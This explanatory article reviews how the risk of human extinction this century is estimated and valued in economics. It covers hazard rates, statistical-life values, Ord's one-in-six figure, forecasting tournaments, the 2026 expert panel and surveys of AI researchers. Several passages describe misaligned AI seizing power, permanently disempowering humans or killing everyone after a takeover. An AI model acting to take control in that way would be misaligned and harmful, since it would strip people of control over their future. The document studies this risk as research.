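# The risk of human extinction this century: how it is estimated and how economics can weigh it

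## What extinction risk means and the economic terms needed to weigh it

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Researchers study what could cause it, how likely it is within a given period, and how much effort societies should put into making it less likely. Possible causes include asteroids, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Much of the attention now goes to two newer ones, superintelligence and engineered pandemics. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental work. Engineered pandemics are outbreaks of a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or built. Estimates of the chance of extinction before 2100 range from well under 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

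Economists' tools were made for losses that end. Output recovers after a recession, and the survivors of a war rebuild their cities and raise children. An analyst can add up the lost income, put a value on the lives, and compare the total with the cost of prevention. Extinction allows no recovery. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, describes the loss as the economy's entire continuation value, meaning the worth of everything expected to follow if humanity survives the present period. How much this changes the calculation depends first on which event a given probability refers to, and then on ethics and mathematics.

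### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans survive, so a disaster that killed seven billion people would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live scattered across the globe and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors as well as what would wreck the world's institutions. Forecasters sometimes use a slightly looser definition so that a question has a checkable answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. In the tournament, 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), gave probabilities for various disasters.

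The same tournament defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a much lower proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, meets that threshold but not the tournament's.

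Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed. Each example counts because the loss is permanent. A collapse followed by recovery centuries later would not count, though nobody living through it could be sure that recovery would come.

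Disempowerment is the existential catastrophe that comes up most in discussions of AI. It means that humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose control over their future. This could happen if misaligned AI (systems pursuing aims their makers or users did not intend) seized power, or if people handed control to AI through a long series of decisions that were each sensible on their own.

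A forecaster with one consistent view of the future can still give four different probabilities. Suppose they divide the possibilities up to 2100 as follows.

| What happens by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over and everyone dies within five years | 5% |
| Misaligned AI takes over, more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and the rest live on without control | 5% |
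| Misaligned AI takes over, few people die, and humans permanently lose control | 10% |
| A war or pandemic kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the survivors recover | 15% |
| None of these | 65% |

This forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent, disempowerment at 15 per cent, existential catastrophe at 20 per cent and global catastrophe at 25 per cent. Many AI surveys ask about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, which this forecaster would answer with 20 per cent. The forecaster's p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, could be 5 or 20 per cent, depending on whether it includes disempowerment.

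The numbers are invented, except for the one-in-four chance of extinction after a takeover, which is a rough guess from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The reasoning is that keeping humans alive would take almost none of a dominant AI's resources, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. Someone who thinks the AI would have no such motive will put the probability of extinction much closer to that of takeover.

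Real estimates differ by similar factors. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 9.05 per cent for a global catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, warns against comparing these figures with the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate, because Ord's is for existential catastrophe and runs to 2120. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review explains that "existential risk" and "extinction risk" differ, but then uses the terms interchangeably.

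### From a century to a year

Most estimates come as a chance per century or a chance by 2100, while economic models usually run year by year. What they need is a hazard rate, the chance that extinction happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is the same every year, then surviving *T* years means surviving each of them in turn, and the yearly hazard *h* follows from the total probability *P*:

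$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

A one-in-six risk per century is equivalent to an annual risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent per century is about 0.01 per cent a year. Dividing the risk per century by 100 is a good approximation for small risks, but it understates the annual risk when the risk is large. For a 50 per cent risk per century, it gives 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.69 per cent.

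The annual risk also depends on the length of the period. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies the formula to the tournament's forecasts with *T* = 78, for the years 2023 to 2100. A 1 per cent risk over that period is nearly 0.013 per cent a year, over a quarter higher than if the same risk were spread across a full century.

A small annual risk of extinction becomes large over centuries. If the risk stayed at 0.18 per cent a year, humanity would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving 500 years and a 16 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Expected survival time is one divided by the annual risk, or hazard, so it would be about 550 years at 0.18 per cent and roughly 10,000 years at 0.01 per cent.

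In a 2019 estimate reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. One in six per century is about 1,600 times that ceiling, so anyone who accepts the one-in-six figure must think that nearly all the danger comes from human activity. The risk researcher Seth Baum has pointed out a weakness in the estimate of natural risk. Early humans did not depend on power grids and global food trade, so a shock they could survive might do more harm now.

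A constant hazard is a simplifying assumption. If the danger from AI falls mostly in the decades when people first build superintelligence, the yearly risk should be high for a while and then drop, and the long-run survival odds above would be far too low. They would be too high if each new technology added a lasting danger.

### Putting a value on a lower risk

Suppose a government can pay for a programme that makes extinction slightly less likely. Economists usually start by calculating the programme's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives.

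Money is a poor unit for those outcomes, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Economists therefore use utility, the wellbeing that people get from what they consume. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the standard formula, someone twice as rich gets half as much utility from one more dollar if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Economists also call γ risk aversion, because it determines which gambles people would accept. A person with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption for good, and a person with a γ of 2 would refuse it. This matters when weighing any technology that might make everyone much richer but might also kill them.

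The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits are marked down in present decisions. A benefit of $1,000 due in a century counts as about $370 today at 1 per cent a year, and as less than $8 at 5 per cent. A hazard rate reduces the value of future benefits by the same arithmetic, but it does so because a benefit only arrives if someone is there to receive it. If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, the chance that anyone will be there after 100 years is five in six. Models of extinction separate the two effects by including a survival term, a factor that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards.

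The programme must also cost no more than people are willing to pay. Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. If each of 1,000 people would pay $7,000 to eliminate a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2005 that the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy had found a median VSL of about $7 million for prime-aged American workers, so the figure is realistic for that time.

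The value of a statistical life (VSL) describes how people trade money against small risks. It is not the price anyone would put on certain death, and it becomes a worse guide as the risk grows. Analysts also can't always price each danger separately. In an example from the American Economic Association, a society that has removed the threat of catastrophic climate change becomes somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence, even though the danger from asteroids hasn't changed.

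All of this requires probabilities, which are hard to estimate partly because disasters seem to have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly as they grow more extreme. Adult height, by contrast, has a thin tail, and no one is twice as tall as the average. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10 per cent of humanity, lowers the rate only tenfold, to 0.2 per cent. Extrapolating to 100 per cent would give 0.02 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent per century. That extrapolation is hard to defend, because the record includes very few disasters that killed close to 10 per cent of humanity and none that killed the last survivors.

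The deeper difficulty is Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities cannot be derived from data or agreed theory. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. A life insurer can look up the chance that a 40-year-old dies this year, but there are no such data on civilisations that built superintelligence. Many people still state probabilities in such cases, but the estimates of two well-informed people may differ a hundredfold, with no agreed way to settle the matter.

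### How the subject developed

*Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) traces writers' worries about human extinction back to the 19th century, but dates the academic field devoted to existential risk to only the past two decades or so. The field's early work came out of a techno-utopian outlook, and a later wave grew from longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the far future. Efforts to prevent such disasters are older than the field, and *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces them back about 75 years, to the beginning of the nuclear age. The main fear about nuclear war became nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail.

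Asteroids gave analysts an easier case because astronomers can count them. Surveys have now tracked 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a one in 120,000 chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, used asteroid defence to show how a very unlikely event could still justify spending when the value of all future lives is counted. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, later did the calculation twice, once assuming that asteroids threaten only mass death and once assuming that they might also cause extinction.

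Richard Posner, an American federal judge and scholar of law and economics, had by then put prices on several such disasters in the book *Catastrophe* (2004). In a talk reported by *Reason*, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, made up of $7 million for each life and another $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Posner's cost for the extinction of the whole human race is lower, at $600 trillion according to a hostile review from the Mises Institute. That is less than $100,000 for each of the more than six billion people then alive. Such totals depend heavily on the value the analyst chooses for each life.

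Climate change drew economists' attention to extreme outcomes. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued, in what became known as the dismal theorem, that a fat tail of possible disasters could overwhelm an ordinary cost–benefit calculation. AI became a central concern from about 2020, when Ord ranked it as the largest single risk in his book *The Precipice*. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within a year or so, economists had built models that weigh the growth AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone.

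## Estimates of the total risk from all causes

Any model that weighs economic growth against human extinction needs a probability of extinction, and for most purposes that probability has to cover all causes. Researchers have estimated it in three ways: by inferring it from how long humanity has survived, by relying on one well-informed person's judgement, and by polling a group. Humanity's long survival is solid evidence, but only about natural risks. Judgements, whether from one person or a group, can also cover the risks people create, but there is very little to check them against.

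### What 200,000 years of survival implies

No one can directly measure the rate of human extinction. An analyst could add up estimates of the risk from each known natural hazard, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but the total might leave out a hazard nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided this problem by asking which extinction rates are compatible with humans having survived until now.

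They assumed that the rate, μ (mu), is the same every year, which fits the fossil record of other species well. If *T* is the total lifespan of the species, the chance of lasting at least *t* years is

$$P(T \ge t)=e^{-\mu t}$$

Fossils of anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, and "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" claims only modest confidence that the risk is below that. Over a century, the two upper limits come to about 0.7 and 0.1 per cent.

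The upper limits on the risk are lower if humanity began earlier. If we count from Moroccan fossils about 315,000 years old, the limits are one in 23,000 and one in 137,000. If we count from the start of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, they are one in 140,000 and one in 870,000. The actual risk could be far smaller than any of these limits.

A well-known objection to this kind of inference is that people can only ask about their risk of extinction if their ancestors survived until someone was able to ask. If language, writing and science take a very long time to develop, any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived for a long time, however dangerous its surroundings were, so its survival would be weak evidence of safety.

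Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how a species comes to have observers, meaning members who can date fossils and reason about them. In the simplest model, observers arise by chance at a constant rate. If extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and observers typically take a million years to appear, nearly every human lineage dies out before it has any. In the few lineages that do produce observers, they appear after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists look back on a history far shorter than humanity's 200,000 years. Even when the expected wait for observers grew without limit, the strict ceiling rose by a factor of only about 1.2, and the looser one by a factor of less than 2.

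The objection does succeed if observers can never appear in less than 200,000 years. Every observer would then see at least that much survival and could learn nothing from it. The authors find this implausible. Someone who uses it to defend an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year has to accept both that humanity survived against odds of hundreds of millions to one and that an early start to science was even less likely. The authors also note that modern behaviour, such as symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. Although art is different from science, a gap of more than 100,000 years makes a fixed timetable hard to believe.

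Other species provide a further check, because their survival didn't depend much on whether humans ever became scientists. The highest extinction rate cited for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about one in 550,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are the one case that is harder to reconcile with the ceiling of one in 87,000 a year. By one estimate, the smaller ones erupt every 17,000 years, which would exceed the ceiling if each eruption killed everyone. Evidently they don't, since people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago.

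The argument applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. With that period and the same one-in-ten standard, the formula rules out only a yearly risk above about 2.8 per cent, which would add up to more than 90 per cent over a century. The formula can't be applied to superintelligence, because it has no record.

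The limited evidence on human-made dangers suggests that they are larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, then by his estimate the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times the strictest upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

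The bound still helps a little with dangers that are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than it was for early humans. This partly answers Baum's worry about modern fragility.

With natural causes capped this low, a total of several per cent per century has to come from somebody's judgement about technology.

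### Toby Ord's one in six

The best-known single judgement is Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), the total combines the risk from AI, which is the largest at one in ten, with engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the chance of a dystopia from which humanity could never recover.

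Ord reached his estimate by considering the evidence on each danger and stating a degree of belief, without using a formula. He warned that his figures were meant to show only the right order of magnitude, so a critic who prefers 10 per cent does not really disagree with him.

Ord's estimate of one in six also allows for his expectation that people will start taking these risks more seriously. If they carried on as before, the risk would be higher. A government deciding whether to fund a new safety programme needs to know the risk without the programme, but Ord's figure already includes the effect of some future safety work.

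In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord reviewed the main risks and judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists had considered. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C, which made the most extreme outcomes seem less likely. Ord noted that these are different kinds of change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, but the research on warming only showed that it had been smaller all along. A lower estimate therefore doesn't always mean that people have become safer.

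Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn. Ord saw no clear direction in pandemic risk. Scientists had developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak.

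Ord also saw mixed changes in AI risk, with competition between large companies raising it and government interest lowering it. He took some comfort from the shift to language models, which do not inherently pursue goals as the earlier game-playing systems did. That shift is now less reassuring, because developers build language models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

Ord gave no new probabilities because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. This is reasonable, since he only ever claimed order-of-magnitude accuracy, but it means that the one-in-six estimate does not show whether the world became safer or more dangerous between 2020 and 2024.

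### From a conference survey to a tournament

Polling a group at least shows how much people's estimates differ. In an early informal survey, the organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008 asked for best guesses about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 19 per cent for human extinction from all causes.

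The survey report advised readers to treat its results with caution. It left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. It also noted unpacking bias, people's tendency to give a higher total when a danger is split into a list of parts. The respondents had been shown such a list, and they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. They ranked weapons based on molecular nanotechnology equal with superintelligent AI as the most likely causes of extinction. Nanotechnology is not among the four big risks that Ord reviewed in 2024, so part of the survey's 19 per cent estimate rests on a fear that has since faded.

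The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes and describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts.

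It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the prize if it happened, and a forecast for 2100 can't be judged in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money therefore rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come first, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. Rewarding these guesses is called reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful and well informed does best by trying to work out the truth, because the others' answers should be close to it. The method did well in earlier experiments on questions with known answers, but it rewards forecasters for sharing a mistake if the whole group makes it.

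The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. For a global catastrophe, the experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 9 per cent.

The experts' median estimate for extinction is six times the superforecasters', while their median for catastrophe is only about twice as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of the chance that a global catastrophe would kill everyone, which is about three in ten for the experts and one in nine for the superforecasters. So the two groups disagreed about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe at least as much as they disagreed about whether one would happen.

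The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite the rewards for persuasion. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove anyone wrong. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, gave a more practical explanation in comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten, complaining that the debate was spread too thinly over the tournament's 59 questions to reach the main points of disagreement.

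People who gave a high estimate for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This pattern might be weaker if forecasters had judged each danger on its own evidence, so a person's total may depend a good deal on a general sense of how fragile the world is. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This counts somewhat in favour of the lower figures, although knowing what others think is a different skill from knowing what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that people with high and low estimates were about equally accurate on the short-term questions it checked, so the record so far does not favour either group.

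Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had a similar question about global catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten reports that its users' estimate was 30 per cent in summer 2022, more than three times the superforecasters' figure at the same time. By the following year it had risen to 38 per cent. The website is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap.

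### The 2026 expert panel

All of the tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament ended. More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute has run since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a series of monthly surveys whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents its results.

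The wave covered global catastrophe, not extinction. It used the same threshold as the tournament, more than 10 per cent of people dead within five years, so a disaster that killed a billion people and left seven billion would count.

Forecasters answered separately for two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP*, written in the panel's early days, describes a rapid scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer.

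If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and the chance of one directly caused by AI at 10 per cent. If progress is slow, the AI figure is 2 per cent. For earlier dates, the median estimates of the AI risk are 5 per cent by 2050 and 1 per cent by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 1 per cent and 0.08 per cent if it is slow.

The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. The median share was 67 per cent under rapid progress and about 30 per cent under slow progress. Dividing the 2 per cent AI risk under slow progress by 0.3 suggests a total risk of about 7 per cent in that scenario. This is rough, because the median of many people's ratios need not equal the ratio of their medians. If the figure is about right, the experts see a risk of around 5 per cent from everything other than AI in both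 scenarios, and AI accounts for nearly all of the difference in total risk.

Respondents disagreed about how to divide the total among causes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve it. Those who gave it a small share thought other dangers were substantial on their own. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus, some forecasters might call the result an AI catastrophe and others a pandemic. A good reason to ask for the risk from any cause is that the answer doesn't depend on how forecasters classify such cases.

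The 15 per cent applies only if AI progress is rapid. An overall estimate would also need the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 per cent and the slow one 28 per cent, with a moderate scenario making up the rest. Those probabilities are more than a year old, and Bouchard (2025), a reader of that announcement, disputed whether the survey question supported them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises the question for making respondents choose between three ready-made scenarios.

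Experts and superforecasters in Wave 9 agreed that smaller disasters are likely. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and members of the public said 35 per cent. Some respondents thought that such events would frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

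Like Ord's one-in-six estimate, the forecasts depend partly on how people respond. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as blocking an initial release because the company had already released them.

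The wave also covered the risk of authoritarian rule, which a count of deaths leaves out. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent and worldwide.

The 15 per cent cannot be reliably converted into a figure for extinction. The tournament's ratios, in which between one in nine and three in ten catastrophes kill everyone, would give a figure between 1.7 and 4.5 per cent. But those ratios come from different people, who answered before the latest AI systems existed, and the right ratio depends on the cause. A hostile AI might hunt down survivors, while a war would probably leave many. The table therefore lists each estimate with the event it refers to.

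| Source | Date | Event | Horizon | Median, or single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 2019 | Extinction from natural causes only | Each year | Below 1 in 87,000 (upper limit) |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 6 (one person's judgement) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, conference survey | 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
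| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Global catastrophe | By 2100 | 9% |
| LEAP Wave 9, experts | May–June 2026 | Global catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100 | 15% |

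## Surveys and expert statements about extinction from AI

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has the longest record of polling researchers about the danger from AI alone. It has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences, with almost the same questions each time. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026, so the figures are two years old.

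### Four rounds of one survey

The last column of the table gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Researchers | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Machines outdo people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Not asked (5% for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
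| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

In the first two rounds, AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences. In 2023 it widened the pool to five conferences and a journal. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15 per cent response rate from 18,459 working addresses. In the 2024 round, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

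Researchers probably did become more worried, though by less than the doubled median implies, since the mean had risen only from 16.2 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few more respondents choose the higher figure. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51 per cent across all versions of the extinction question, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

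The surveyed researchers also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, since about three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1 per cent, which suggests that they don't consider the danger imaginary.

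AI Impacts thinks the sample also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names.

### What the wording changes

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version has a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version uses the general cause and adds "within the next 100 years".

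Each of the narrower versions describes only part of what the general one covers. If terrorists used an obedient AI to design a plague that killed everyone, that would count under the general version but not under the loss-of-control version. The chance of losing control in this way therefore can't be higher than the general chance. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for the loss-of-control version and 5 per cent for the general one. The 2023 answers to the 100-year version were more consistent with the general one, with the same median and a slightly lower mean, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives as 14.4 per cent.

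The likely reason is that people can picture a named route to disaster more easily than disaster in general, which is similar to the unpacking bias that affected the 2008 Oxford survey. Wording alone moved the median by five points, as much as the change between 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers the survey's critics, Grace accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the framing changes.

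All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, which Grace lists among the survey's weaknesses. Nobody knows how much of a typical answer refers to everyone dying. Grace suspects that the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote comments about other outcomes. If a researcher's 10 per cent referred entirely to AI takeover, and a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, which is Redwood Research's rough guess, that researcher's probability of extinction would be 2.5 per cent. An economic model with a survival term should use this probability of extinction rather than the combined 10 per cent.

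### Who did not reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to take its surveys do not respond. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that researchers who see little danger may not have opened the 2023 survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who responded.

Grace replies that a response rate of 15 per cent is normal for a survey of this size, since a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys led her to expect about 10 per cent when more than 20,000 people are invited. She also notes that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and that AI Impacts paid respondents to give people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, which means that few quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

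Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have filled in a survey to promote a cause they had barely considered.

This makes it hard to believe that the 5 per cent came from worried campaigners. It does less to rule out bias from researchers who ignore the survey because they think the whole subject is silly. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, but only 12 gave any. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

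The defence is also stronger for the 2023 figure than for the new one. Grace calculated that the 2023 median would still have been 5 per cent even if the least worried 5 per cent had dropped out early and another 5 per cent had skipped the question. The 2024 median of 10 per cent is much less secure, because only 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more. If the researchers who did not reply were even slightly less worried than those who did, the true median would be lower.

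### Is a probability the right thing to ask for?

Other critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of such questions for promoting a particular view of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their concerns are.

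In their own survey, in the summer of 2024, they instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which might include some fears of a takeover.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster at some unknown date and still worry most about fake news before the next election. The AI Impacts respondents answered rather similarly when asked about the next 30 years. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3 per cent figure reflects priorities, and no one can convert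 it into a chance of extinction.

The two teams have also argued about response rates. Grace puts the rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they count different stages of the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations, and 7,595 people (7.6 per cent) started the survey, but only 4,260 responses (about 4 per cent) were analysed.

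Another worry about framing is that people who rarely use probabilities may write 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found that one group's answers fell nearly a millionfold when the question gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that this result is startling and, as far as she knows, has appeared only once. She adds that if people meant tiny numbers, those who had thought hardest about the subject should give lower answers, but in her survey they gave similar or slightly higher ones.

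Grace thinks the figures are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and she does not claim that they are reliable forecasts. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to multiply the probability by the value of the world's future.

### Polls of people who already worry

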